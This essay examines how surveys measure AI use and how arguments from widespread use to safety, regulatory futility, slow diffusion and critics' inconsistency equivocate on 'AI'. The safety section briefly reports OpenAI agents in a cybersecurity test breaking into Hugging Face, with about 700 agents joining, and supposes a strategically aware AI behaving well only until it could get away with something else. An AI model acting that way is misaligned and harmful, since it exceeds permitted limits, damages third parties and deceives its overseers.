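Maese, in *Americans Use AI in Everyday Products Without Realizing It*, reports on a survey of nearly 4,000 American adults in late November and early December 2024. The polling company Gallup ran it with Telescope, an organisation that promotes responsible technology. They defined AI as "computer systems able to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence", which is the old definition by task. When asked whether they had used an AI-enabled product in the past seven days, 36% of respondents said yes, 50% said no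 and 14% weren't sure.

Gallup also asked about six common kinds of product that have AI features. In the past week, 87% of adults had used a weather app or website, 83% a streaming service, 82% a shopping app or website, 81% social media, 81% a navigation app or website, and 50% a virtual assistant such as Siri or Alexa. 99% had used at least one of the six, and 83% at least four. Among people who said they had not used an AI-enabled product, half had used five or six of the products. Maese concludes that the 64% of Americans who answered "no" or "not sure" use products with AI features without realising it.

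The 99% are people who used the products, but some of them may not have used the AI features. A viewer can ignore a streaming service's recommendations and search for a title, and a weather app may only show a forecast from a conventional physics simulation. The distinction matters less for social media, where a learned model usually chooses which posts people see and in what order. So most American adults, perhaps more than 80%, probably used some AI feature that week, but Gallup didn't measure this.

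Survey results can change a great deal when people are asked about an AI feature rather than the product that may contain it. In February 2026, the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 American adults whether they had a thermostat at home, and 90% did (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). Pew then explained that some thermostats use AI, for example to learn a household's heating patterns, and asked whether theirs was one of them. Only 11% of all adults said yes. For vacuum cleaners, the figures were 92% and 13%. Gallup's 99% would fall much less if people were asked this way, because most large shopping sites use AI, while most thermostats don't. People can also be wrong about whether their thermostat uses AI.

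The clearest misunderstanding in Gallup's results concerns virtual assistants, which must recognise speech and work out what the speaker wants. Of the people who said they had not used an AI-enabled product, 35% had used a virtual assistant that week, as had 47% of those who weren't sure. The virtual assistant users in these two groups make up about 24% of all adults (0.35 × 50% + 0.47 × 14%), which is a safer minimum than 64% for the share of people who were using AI without recognising it.

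Suppose a retired teacher checks a weather app every morning, orders groceries from a supermarket's website and has never opened a chatbot. She has used two of Gallup's six products, so she belongs to the 99%. She would probably answer "no" to the direct question, which would also put her in the 64%. Whether she has actually used AI depends on things she can't see, such as how the website ranks the results when she searches for bread. A survey about chatbots would count her as a non-user.

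### What people have in mind when they answer

Asking people directly whether they use AI partly tests what they know about it. In December 2022, just after ChatGPT appeared, Pew Research Center quizzed 11,004 adults on everyday uses of AI. *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities* reports that 68% recognised AI in fitness trackers that analyse exercise and sleep, 65% in customer service chatbots, 64% in product recommendations, 62% in security cameras that recognise faces and 57% in music recommendations. Spam filters were the hardest, at 51%. Only 30% of people got all six right.

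Even these figures may be too high. Each question had four possible answers and a "not sure" option, so someone who guessed would be right a quarter of the time. If everyone who didn't know had guessed, only about 35% would have known about spam filters, since 35% plus a quarter of the remaining 65% is about 51%. The true figure is probably between 35% and 51%, because many people will have chosen "not sure" instead of guessing.

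Pew also asked the same people how often they interacted with AI. Among those who got all six questions right, 44% said at least several times a day, compared with 12% of those who got two or fewer right. Part of this gap may reflect a real difference in use, since people who knew more about AI also spent more time online. But nearly everyone with an email account has a spam filter that runs all day, whether or not they know about it. It is debatable whether this counts as "using" AI, because the account's owner does nothing.

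Pew has asked several times how often people interact with AI. The share who said at least several times a day fell from 27% in December 2022 to 22% in February 2024, even though chatbots were spreading quickly. This was probably because ChatGPT changed what people meant by "AI", so that they no longer thought of recommendations and face recognition, rather than because they were using less of it. By February 2026 the share had risen to about 36%.

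In that latest survey, Pew asked people to name the first type of AI that came to mind. Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29%, followed by robots and science fiction at 8%. Only 2% named virtual assistants and fewer than 0.5% named agents. Pew's list had no separate category for predictive text. Increasingly, then, when a survey asks about "AI" without giving examples, a large minority of respondents answer with chatbots in mind.

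### Half of American adults use chatbots

Naming products in the survey question removes much of this uncertainty. In February 2026, Pew asked, "Do you ever use an artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot?", and 49% of adults said yes. About 24% used one at least daily, including 4% who used one almost constantly.

In August 2024 the figure was 33%, but Pew worded the question differently then. It asked whether people had *ever used* a chatbot, and asked only those who had heard of chatbots. These differences probably don't explain the rise. Someone who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 and gave up should say yes to the old question and no to the new one, so the new wording should, if anything, produce a lower number. People who had never heard of chatbots are also unlikely to have knowingly used one.

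Even a question about chatbots leaves out many people who use the same kind of model in another form. In the same survey, 60% of adults said they read the AI summaries that appear above search results, and another 10% weren't sure. Since 49% use a chatbot, at least 11% of adults read these summaries but do not use one. They use generative AI as an embedded feature, without having to choose it or give it instructions.

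This may explain why another survey found a higher number than Pew's. Brookings' *How are Americans using AI?* reports that 57% of 1,163 adults surveyed in June 2025 said they used generative AI for at least one personal purpose. Of these users, 74% named internet searches or web browsing, which could easily include reading a summary that Google displayed automatically. The 57% is close to Pew's figure for summaries and well above its figure for chatbots, although Brookings ran its survey eight months earlier.

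The share of people who use AI at work also depends on who is counted. In the Brookings survey, 21% of all adults used generative AI in their work. When Brookings left out people who were not working, such as retirees, the figure rose to between 27% and 29%, depending on the size of the business.

### The Census Bureau changes its question

The main source of figures on AI use by American firms is the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every two weeks with a sample of about 1.2 million businesses. Between September 2023 and October 2025, the Bureau asked businesses whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the last two weeks, giving machine learning, natural language processing, virtual agents and voice recognition as examples. The Bureau kept the wording narrow because it wanted to count significant uses rather than simple tasks such as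 drafting emails.

In November 2025 the Bureau began asking whether a firm used AI in "any of its business functions", rather than in "producing goods or services". *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026), an analysis by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis and their colleagues, reports that measured adoption rose almost immediately from about 10% of firms to 17%. Many firms were already using AI for marketing, administration or finance and could now report it, so the jump did not reflect a sudden increase in use.

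The effect varied by industry. In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a note for the Federal Reserve, Allen (2026) found that, of five large industries, professional services such as law, accounting and consulting had the smallest proportional increase. Adoption there rose by 47%, or 10.6 percentage points. In manufacturing it rose by 159%, or 7.5 points, which implies a rise from just under 5% of firms to about 12%. This makes sense, because a consultant who drafts a report with AI is producing a service, but a furniture maker who drafts an advertisement with AI isn't producing furniture, so the old question missed more of the furniture makers' use.

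Growth since then has been slower than the change of wording might suggest. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts adoption at 19.8% of firms in early May 2026. That is nearly triple the 7% of early 2025, but a large part of the rise happened when the Bureau changed the wording.

### Why European figures predict a higher number

Before the change, the American figures puzzled researchers. Between 35% and 40% of American workers said they used AI at work, but only 5% to 7% of firms reported using it. American workers were also more likely than European workers to use AI, while American firms seemed less likely than European firms to use it.

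The European survey of firms covers 32 countries. It asks whether a firm uses any of eight specific technologies, such as speech recognition and software that generates text, for any purpose, and what those purposes are. Among EU firms that use AI, 35% use it for marketing and sales, 31% for organising business processes, 23% for accounting and related work, and 21% for production. So, on average, about five times as many European firms use AI for any purpose as use it in production.

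The St. Louis Fed economists applied this relationship to the United States. In early 2025, about 7% of American firms used AI in producing goods or services, compared with an EU average of about 4%. If the European pattern held in America, about 34% of American firms would have been using AI for some purpose, roughly the same share as in the Netherlands, and most of Europe's apparent lead would disappear.

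But the revised American question produced only 17%, half the predicted figure. That prediction was for early 2025, and the new question came at the end of the year. By October 2025 the old question was producing 10%, which would predict about 45% under the European pattern, so the real gap is larger.

The exclusion of small firms from the European survey explains little of the gap between the European and American figures. The survey leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees, and small firms often use less AI, but when the economists left the same firms out of the American data, it made little difference.

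They think the form of the question is a better explanation. A manager asked about "artificial intelligence" in general may not think of the software that transcribes phone calls, but will probably recognise it in a list that includes speech recognition. Rates were higher in two special editions of the American survey that asked in more detail about technologies or business functions. Allen adds that, after two years of the narrower question, firms may still assume the Census Bureau is interested only in substantial use. The two-week limit may also exclude firms that use AI occasionally.

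The prediction may be too high because it assumes that the firms that said yes to the old American question were using AI in production in the European sense. If 18% of American firms use AI, and 21% of those use it in production, as in the EU, then about 3.8% of American firms use AI in production (0.21 × 18%). That is far below the 10% who said yes to the old question. American firms may use AI in production more than European firms do. But some may have counted marketing or emails as "producing goods or services", and multiplying their answers by five would count those uses twice.

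There is some support for this second possibility. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), which uses the Census Bureau's more detailed survey, found that 52% of American firms using AI used it for sales and marketing, while production was among the least common functions. This looks broadly similar to the European pattern, which makes it hard to accept 10% as a measure of production alone.

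### Counting firms or counting workers

Adoption estimates also differ widely depending on whether each firm counts equally or is weighted by its number of employees. If nine shops have two employees each, one company has 982, and only the company uses AI, then adoption is 10% counting firms equally. Weighted by employees, it is 98%, because 982 of the 1,000 workers belong to a firm that uses AI. American employment is also concentrated in large firms. Allen's figures show that firms with at least 250 employees are 0.9% of all firms but employ 56% of the workers.

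In late 2025, the Census Bureau found that about 18% of firms used AI. A Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey of business executives found that 78% of workers were at firms that had adopted it. Allen attributes much of the gap to differences in weighting and in which firms each survey reached. Both probably contribute, but *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* shows that weighting the Census Bureau's answers by employment raises the figure only from 18% to 32%, so most of the gap must have other causes. The executives may know more about what their firms do, may count lighter use, or may feel pressure to report adoption.

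Surveys that rely on volunteers or large companies can produce even higher estimates. A report by the consultancy McKinsey, cited by Brookings, put firms' adoption at 72% when the Census Bureau's estimate was about 9%. McKinsey's sample contained too many large corporations to represent American business as a whole.

In a November 2025 survey that Allen cites, about 41% of American workers said they used generative AI for their jobs. Bonney and colleagues also found 41%, but their figure is the share of employment at firms where at least one person uses generative AI. If one employee at a 1,000-person company drafts letters with a chatbot, all 1,000 employees count towards that figure.

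The two figures can hardly both be right. If 41% of workers used generative AI themselves, the share working alongside at least one user would have to be considerably higher, unless every worker at those firms used it. The most likely reason for the mismatch is that the person answering for a firm doesn't know what all the staff are doing. Bonney and colleagues also found that workers can use AI in firms that have not adopted it. EIG (2026), a policy research organisation, warns that specialised software may contain AI that its users don't know about, so even a careful survey of workers may undercount use.

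A bakery with four employees shows how much these choices matter. It bakes bread as it did thirty years ago. One employee uses a chatbot every week to write flyers for the shop window, and nobody there uses AI for anything else.

| How the survey counts | What the bakery adds to the result |
|---|---|
| Census Bureau until October 2025: AI in producing goods or services | A firm that doesn't use AI |
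| Census Bureau since November 2025: AI in any business function | A firm that uses AI |
| European survey of firms | Nothing, because it has fewer than ten employees |
| Firms weighted by employment, with the new Census question | Four workers at a firm that uses AI |
| Survey of workers | One user and three non-users |

If every firm in a country were like this bakery, reported adoption would have risen from 0% to 100% when the Census Bureau changed its question, even though only a quarter of workers used AI and the bread had not changed. All three figures would be correct. The old question is best for finding out whether AI has changed how firms make things, and the survey of workers is best for finding out how many people use it at work.

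They also show little about how much AI a firm uses. The bakery counts as one AI-using firm, and so does a software company whose agents write most of its code. In the November 2025 survey of workers, 41% used generative AI for their jobs, 35% had used it at least once in the previous week, and only 12% had used it daily. In the Atlanta survey, 35% of executives typically used AI for no more than an hour a week. Arguments about how fast AI is changing the economy depend heavily on these lower numbers.

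### More than a billion chatbot users

The best-known worldwide figures come from the companies. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, and repeated the figure in the following months. Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini app has more than 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier. The app had already passed 1 billion by August 11. EconoTimes' *Google Says Its Gemini App Passed One Billion Monthly Users* (2026) notes that Google gave only a lower bound, so the actual number could be well above a billion.

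The world has roughly 8.3 billion people, so ChatGPT's figure of 1.2 billion equals about 14% of the population, and Gemini's figure equals at least 12%. The shares are higher among adults alone. Quartz reported that ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users in July 2025 amounted to nearly 10% of the world's adults. On the same basis, 1.2 billion would be about 17%.

The two services' combined total of 2.2 billion users, equal to more than a quarter of humanity, is not a reliable count of the people who use a chatbot, mainly because many people use both. Pew's American figures show how large the overlap can be. In February 2026, 44% of adults used ChatGPT, 24% Gemini, 17% Copilot, 14% Meta AI, 8% Grok, 6% Claude and 3% Character.ai. These add up to 116%, although only 49% of adults used any chatbot.

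The shares of American adults who used ChatGPT and Gemini, the two largest chatbots, add up to 68%. Only 49% used any chatbot, so at least 19% must have used both. That is about four fifths of Gemini's American users. If the same proportion held worldwide, Gemini would add only about 200 million people to ChatGPT's 1.2 billion, for a total of 1.4 billion, or 17% of the world. This is only an illustration, because habits differ between countries, and in some Gemini may reach many people who have never used ChatGPT.

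The counts also cover different periods, a month for Gemini and a week for ChatGPT. Someone who opens each app once a month is included in every monthly Gemini count but in only about one in four weekly ChatGPT counts. ChatGPT's monthly total must therefore be higher than 1.2 billion, by an unknown amount.

A "user" isn't always one person, either. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) points to a footnote in a 2025 study by OpenAI researchers and academics. The study counted logged-in users by account and logged-out users by cookies, the small files that a website stores in a browser. Someone with separate accounts for work and home would count twice. So would someone who used ChatGPT without logging in and either switched devices or deleted their cookies between visits. The count could also be too low, since a family that shares one account would count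 as a single user. It isn't clear whether OpenAI still counts in exactly this way.

Both figures also leave out people who use only other chatbots, such as Meta AI or China's DeepSeek. People who only read the AI summaries above Google's search results are presumably not counted as users of the Gemini app. It is still safe to say that more than a billion people use chatbots, because double counting would have to be severe to bring the true total below that. But the figures are not reliable enough to give a precise share of the world's population.

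### From any AI feature to an agent every day

Much less is known about how many people use agents. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI reported over 2 million weekly users of Codex, its programming agent, when ChatGPT had more than 900 million, or about 450 times as many. The number of people using agents must be much higher by now, because Codex was growing quickly and other companies offer agents too. But even fifty times Codex's 2 million users would be only about 1% of the world's population.

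Companies may use agents more widely than individuals do, though the evidence is thin. In a 2025 poll of finance and accounting professionals by the consultancy Deloitte, which Brookings cites, 13.5% worked at firms that already used "agentic AI". The count also depends on what qualifies as an agent. Hundreds of millions of people may already use agents if a chatbot counts as one whenever it searches the web before answering, but far fewer do if an agent has to plan and carry out a long task. None of these figures measures how many people can use the strongest agents.

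The table is ordered from the loosest meaning of "using AI" to the strictest. Its rows cover different years and groups of people, so the gaps between them are only approximate.

| What counts as using AI | Who and when | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Using any of six kinds of product with AI features in the past week | US adults, late 2024 (Maese) | 99% |
| Ever reading AI summaries in search results | US adults, February 2026 (Gottfried and colleagues) | 60% |
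| Ever using a chatbot | US adults, February 2026 (Gottfried and colleagues) | 49% |
| Using generative AI for work | US workers, November 2025 (Allen) | 41% |
| Using a chatbot at least daily | US adults, February 2026 (Gottfried and colleagues) | 24% |
| Using ChatGPT in a given week | World population, late 2026 (Radar Digital) | About 14%, if each user is one person |
| Using generative AI for work daily | US workers, November 2025 (Allen) | 12% |
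| Using the agent Codex in a given week | World population, earlier in 2026 (OpenAI) | About 0.02% |
| Using any agent daily | World population, late 2026 | Unknown, but probably a few per cent at most |

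## What follows from the fact that AI is already in wide use?

In late 2024, 99% of American adults used at least one product with AI features in a single week, and more than a billion people now use chatbots. Facts like these can support a conclusion about advanced AI only if "AI" means the same thing throughout the argument. This applies to the conclusions that advanced AI is probably safe, that restricting it is futile, that its effects will come slowly, and that people who object to it are inconsistent.

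### The substitution test

Equivocation is a fault in which a word changes meaning within an argument. An example is the argument that a feather is light, nothing light is dark, and therefore no feather is dark. "Light" refers to weight in the first premise and colour in the second, and no single meaning makes both premises true.

The absurd conclusion gives this one away. With "AI" the fault is easier to miss, because the meanings are closer together and the conclusion is often something that reasonable people believe for other reasons. A simple test helps:

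1. Write out the conclusion and all the premises, including any that the speaker left unsaid.
2. Choose one definition, or one kind of system, and put it in every place where "AI" stands.
3. Check whether each premise is still true, and whether the conclusion is still the one the speaker wanted.
4. Repeat with the other definitions that people might have in mind.

If no definition passes, the argument fails as stated, though its conclusion may still be true. Sometimes an extra premise can repair it by explicitly linking two kinds of AI, such as "experience with chatbots is a good guide to agents". The argument then no longer equivocates, but the new premise needs evidence.

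### "Billions have used AI without a catastrophe"

Written out in full, the argument from wide use to safety has three premises:

- Billions of people have used AI for years.
- Their use has not caused a catastrophe.
- Anything that billions of people have used for years without a catastrophe is probably safe.
- Therefore, advanced AI is probably safe.

With "predictive text" in every place, the premises hold, but the conclusion is only that predictive text is probably safe, which nobody disputed.

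If "AI" means chatbots, the first premise is roughly true, although ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022. Narayanan and Kapoor mention "AI psychosis" and other chatbot harms that surprised most observers in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. None of these harms amounts to a catastrophe, so it is reasonable to think that chatbots like today's are unlikely to cause one in ordinary use.

If "AI" means the strongest agents, the first premise, that AI is already in wide use, is false. Probably at most a few per cent of people use any agent daily, and the strongest agents are new. Their short record also includes a serious incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation group METR found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. If "AI" means "transformative AI" in Karnofsky's sense, nobody has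 used it.

The number of users also makes the safety record look more informative than it is. A billion users would amount to roughly a billion tests if the danger were like a bad reaction to a medicine, which affects one patient at a time. But if the danger comes from what a new model can do, each generation of models is closer to a single test. Suppose there have been ten generations, each with a 26% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of no catastrophe in all ten would be about 5% (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05). At the usual 95% confidence level, ten safe generations therefore rule out only a risk above about 26% per generation. Even this assumes that the risk stays constant, while the worry is that it grows as models become more capable.

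A defender can reply that AI's abilities grow gradually. If each system is only a little stronger than the last, serious trouble should appear first in milder forms, and experience with weaker systems is then some evidence about stronger ones. Engineers reason in this way when they load a new bridge a little at a time and watch for cracks. It works for materials that bend before they break, but not for glass. For AI, the reasoning holds to the extent that four conditions are true:

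- The steps between systems are small compared with the distance from the first signs of trouble to a catastrophe.
- Stronger systems fail in the same ways as weaker ones. A chatbot's bad advice tells us little about an agent that can break into computers.
- People notice the milder failures and have time to fix them before the next system arrives.
- A system behaves the same way with a lot of power as with a little. One that was strategically aware, in Carlsmith's sense, might have a reason to behave well only until it could get away with something else.

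Gradual growth in AI ability does not by itself guarantee enough time to fix problems. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* compares it to the face of Everest, which is continuous, "but you still wouldn't want to ski down it". Suppose engineers need six months to find and fix a new kind of failure. In that time, systems become about 1.4 times as able if ability doubles smoothly every year, but 64 times as able if it doubles smoothly every month.

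The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which superintelligent AI leads to disaster, also compares AI to COVID-19. In early March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen distinguished "growthers", who extrapolated the rising number of cases, from "base-raters", who relied on the fact that most of the world usually doesn't change very quickly. The base-raters' approach works well in most years but failed in 2020. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that other scares, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910, came to nothing. The comparison shows that past stability is weak evidence about something that is growing fast, but it doesn't show that AI will follow the same curve as the virus.

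The Hugging Face attack counts against the strongest agents' record, but it is also the kind of early, limited failure that the gradual view predicts. How reassuring this is depends on whether developers can fix the cause before much stronger agents arrive.

Long experience with one kind of AI system is some evidence about the next, slightly stronger system of the same kind, provided that people have had time to learn from the earlier system's failures. But the wide use of AI today does not support conclusions about advanced AI in general.

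### "AI is everywhere, so restricting it is futile"

This argument has two premises. AI is everywhere, and nobody can effectively restrict something that is everywhere.

For keyboards, both premises are plausible. Google's keyboard network takes up 1.4 megabytes and works without a connection, so a ban would mean inspecting billions of phones. Training a replacement would also be easy. If one AI chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, it could complete the training run estimated earlier for Google's network, about 8 × 10^16 operations, in 200 seconds. Restricting keyboards would be futile, but no serious proposal includes such a restriction.

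The first premise is false if "AI" is replaced with "the training of frontier models", because only a few companies train these models, even though people use them almost everywhere. The same chip would need about 7,900 years to perform 10^26 operations, California's threshold. A company would need about 29,000 such chips running together to finish in 100 days, and a facility of that size is much easier to find than an app on a phone.

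The second premise is also doubtful. Wide use makes something hard to abolish, but governments can still set rules about who may make it and how. Cars are everywhere, yet governments license drivers, set speed limits and require working brakes.

Chatbots fall in between. A ban would anger many people, but it would be technically feasible for a chatbot that runs on a company's own servers, because the company can switch it off. Nobody can switch off a model whose files people have already downloaded, so the argument has some force for those models.

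Actual proposals mostly concern future systems rather than existing ones. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project recommend a deal between the major powers that would spread the development of superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. Rodriguez and Cox describe the group's *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to ban runaway self-improvement and verify each other's compliance. Superintelligence then arrives in 2040, and economic growth roughly doubles every year even during the slowdown. Ordinary use of AI could keep rising under such a deal.

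There are good reasons to doubt that such a deal would work. The two governments might not agree to it, or one might cheat. Better training methods might also let developers reach the same abilities with fewer chips, which would make violations harder to detect. But none of these doubts depends on whether everyday AI tools such as autocorrect are already in wide use.

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose drastic restrictions on other grounds. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they argued that measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a "normal" technology. In a set of slides based on the essay and sharing its title, Narayanan adds that keeping powerful AI in few hands makes shocks more sudden when they do come. The idea seems to be that a society can strengthen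 its defences as it goes if it meets new abilities gradually, but not if they are restricted and then leak all at once. This argument that restrictions would be harmful assumes they would have some effect, so it differs from the argument that they would be futile.

The futility argument therefore does not apply to limits on training frontier models, though it still applies to small models that anyone can train and to models that people have already copied.

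### "Technologies spread slowly, so AI's effects will come slowly"

Narayanan and Kapoor have made the best-known case that AI's effects will be slow. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay presents "AI is normal technology" as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean trivial. They expect AI to transform the economy and society, but over decades.

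They reach this timescale by separating several processes that people often lump together. Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider social process by which it spreads and people reorganise their work around it. In an example from Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, a new language model is an invention, a better legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and law firms taking up the tool in large numbers is diffusion.

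Narayanan divides diffusion into early adoption and later adaptation, and links each stage to a kind of evidence and to the factors that slow it down.

| Stage | Example | Evidence | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers herding around the same ideas |
| Innovation | A code editor with AI | Studies of how much a product improves people's work | The gap between being able to do a task and doing it reliably |
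| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | The time people need to learn, and concerns about safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

The table shows why a high benchmark score doesn't imply a large economic effect. An AI system may pass the bar exam, but lawyers' daily work doesn't consist of answering exam questions. A breakthrough in the top row can take years to reach the bottom one. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks.

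#### Which AI is the evidence about?

Part of their evidence comes from about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, in areas such as criminal justice, insurance and child protection. Most of this software used decades-old statistical techniques. One reason for caution about newer methods was that they are harder to test. A tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, seemed accurate when its developer checked it but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

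AI Futures Project replies that this evidence is about the AI of the 2010s. A hospital had to buy such a tool, connect it to its systems and train its doctors, whereas a doctor can get a chatbot's opinion by typing a question. The reply is in effect an application of the substitution test. If we replace "AI" with "predictive tools of the 2010s" throughout the argument, the evidence for slow adoption is good, but the conclusion is only about those tools. If we replace it with "language models", the same evidence no longer supports the premise.

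The reply is stronger because Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in *AI Snake Oil* that ChatGPT and loan software have almost nothing in common. If so, slow adoption of one is weak evidence about the other. But they say openly that their thesis covers everything people call AI, so they aren't equivocating. They think the main limits lie outside the technology. A hospital, for example, is equally liable for a wrong diagnosis whether the mistake came from a regression or a language model. That is the kind of linking premise the test allows, and it is plausible for official decisions but much less so for a doctor who consults a chatbot privately.

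Narayanan and Kapoor say self-driving cars have taken two decades to develop because safety limits how quickly a company can expand its tests on real roads. The AI Futures Project thinks they have taken so long because AI systems need far more data than teenagers, who learn to drive in a few months. If that is right, development could speed up as AI learns more efficiently, but the cars would still need permission to drive.

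#### How much do people use it?

The two sides also read figures about chatbots differently. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use by legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that "deployment is not diffusion". They cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but often for tasks like transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023.

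Their best figure is about "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering. Almost a year after these became available in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. The figure dates from 2025, but GPT-5, released that August, selected automatically when to use thinking, and use of thinking models rose dramatically. This happened because OpenAI had changed a default, not because users had learned to pick the right model. A developer can therefore remove some barriers to early adoption almost overnight, but a new default can't remove others, such as the need for a law firm to reorganise its work.

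Time spent using AI is a better measure of its importance than the number of users. In August 2024, about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that an hour of use saved about 15 minutes. The AI Futures Project doubts that hours measure importance, because people spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and a government official could get a tariff policy from a chatbot in one session.

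More recent evidence still favours slow diffusion in everyday life. By late 2025, only 12% of American workers used generative AI daily for their jobs. In *When will average people feel AI's impact?* (Lambert, 2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert calls AI "still a rounding error in everyday life" and thinks the revolution could take a century. In the talk *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026), the technology scholar Lee Vinsel says people have taken up generative AI in a thoroughly normal way. Early adopters show others what is possible, and most people wait until a tool is obviously useful. However, one earlier argument for slow diffusion is now much weaker. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed to a slowdown in ChatGPT's growth, from 100 million users to 200 million in about a year, but it now has 1.2 billion weekly users.

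#### Adoption by a few

The AI Futures Project cares most about adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces, and its argument doesn't depend on everyone adopting AI quickly. The companies matter most because they could use AI to build better AI, which would speed up the next round of improvement. Few regulations slow their internal use, and their staff already know how to use the latest models. Surveys of hospitals or furniture makers don't measure how AI companies use AI to build better AI.

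AI companies already use AI heavily in their own work. Ortiz's *Recursive R&D Atlas* cites a figure from Anthropic that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the company's merged production code as of May 2026. But the share of code is a poor measure of how much faster research goes. If coding takes 40% of the time on a research project and AI makes it ten times as fast, the project takes 60% + 4% = 64% of the original time, so it goes only about 1.6 times as fast. Experiments still have to run, and somebody still has to decide which ones are worth running. In Epoch AI's test, when models that could do the coding had to invent their own method, they fell far short of a human one.

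Narayanan and Kapoor don't think self-improvement would lead to superintelligence, because a better design can't remove obstacles outside the machine. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* lists court cases, regulation, old computer systems and political resistance among these obstacles. Yet they concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Narayanan (2026) states this condition more prominently in *What will be left for us to work on?*, saying the framework is right "unless and until" there is some such discontinuity. Narayanan still doesn't expect a laboratory milestone to put everyone out of work suddenly.

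In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement by both camps, the AI Futures Project's members also expect continuous progress rather than a sudden jump, but with rapid acceleration around the time AI automates AI research. Slow effects so far are compatible with that forecast. *AI is Not Normal Technology* grants that impacts may well arrive gradually at first, but objects that this doesn't imply AI is continuous with earlier technologies.

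The two sides therefore need different evidence, and a count of chatbot users is not enough for either. Narayanan and Kapoor need to know how many hours people use AI, for which tasks, and whether firms have changed how they work. That evidence mostly supports them so far. The AI Futures Project needs to know how much AI speeds up AI research, where the evidence shows heavy use but not yet a runaway loop.

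AI's effects can come quickly even when it spreads slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor say that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, but a single group could deploy an agent to attack a power grid while most firms were still deciding whether to adopt AI.

A weaker version of the argument still holds. AI's effects will probably come slowly where they depend on millions of people and firms changing how they work, unless AI begins to improve itself much faster than it does now. They could come much sooner where only a few users are needed.

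### "You already use AI, so you can't object to it"

Suppose a teacher refuses to use chatbots and wants her school to ban them. A colleague points out that she already uses AI in her word processor's spelling correction and her email's spam filter, and concludes that she is inconsistent.

His argument works only if "AI" means the same thing when she objects to it and when she uses it. If it means any AI feature, she uses AI but never objected to it in that sense. If it means chatbots, she objects to AI but doesn't use it. Neither meaning makes both premises true, so the argument fails.

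The colleague could try again by asking why she objects. She can reject chatbots and keep the spell-checker without contradiction if her reason doesn't apply to the spell-checker.

| Reason for rejecting chatbots | Does it apply to a spell-checker? |
|---|---|
| They make confident false claims | Hardly. A checker can suggest the wrong word, but the writer can see it |
| They do students' thinking for them | No, unless spelling is what the students are meant to learn |
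| Companies trained them on books without the writers' permission | Not if the checker uses a word list, but possibly if it runs on a language model |
| Training them takes a great deal of electricity | Not if the checker is small |
| They make a few large companies more powerful | Yes, if one of those companies makes the checker |
| Software should not learn from people's private writing | Yes, if the checker trains on what its users type |

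The charge of inconsistency can be valid in the last two rows. Someone who objects to the power of large technology companies but happily uses their keyboards has to explain the difference. They may have a good explanation, such as that a keyboard adds very little to a company's power.

The third row is harder for the user to check, because some spelling tools now run on general models. A novelist who boycotts chatbots over their training data might use a similar model every day without knowing it. That doesn't make the novelist inconsistent, and they can switch the feature off once they find out.

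Some AI use is also involuntary. In How to Think About Technology, Vinsel distinguishes people who choose a tool from those whose managers force it on them, and says that in the second case the managers are making the decision. An employee who must use a chatbot at work can object to chatbots without contradiction, and so can someone who reads an AI summary because a search engine put it at the top of the page.

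Even people who willingly use AI can want rules for it. A driver can support lower speed limits, and a person who uses a chatbot every day can want governments to slow the training of stronger models. Critics also object to very different things. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk about AI in education, Watters (2026) rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's label. Pointing out that a critic's email has a spam filter doesn't answer that kind of objection.

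The charge of inconsistency succeeds against someone who says that all AI is wrong, means it literally, and knowingly uses a keyboard that uses a neural network. That person should either give up the keyboard or say more exactly what is wrong. But the inconsistency would count only against the person. Their claim about AI could still be true, just as a smoker can be right that smoking causes cancer.

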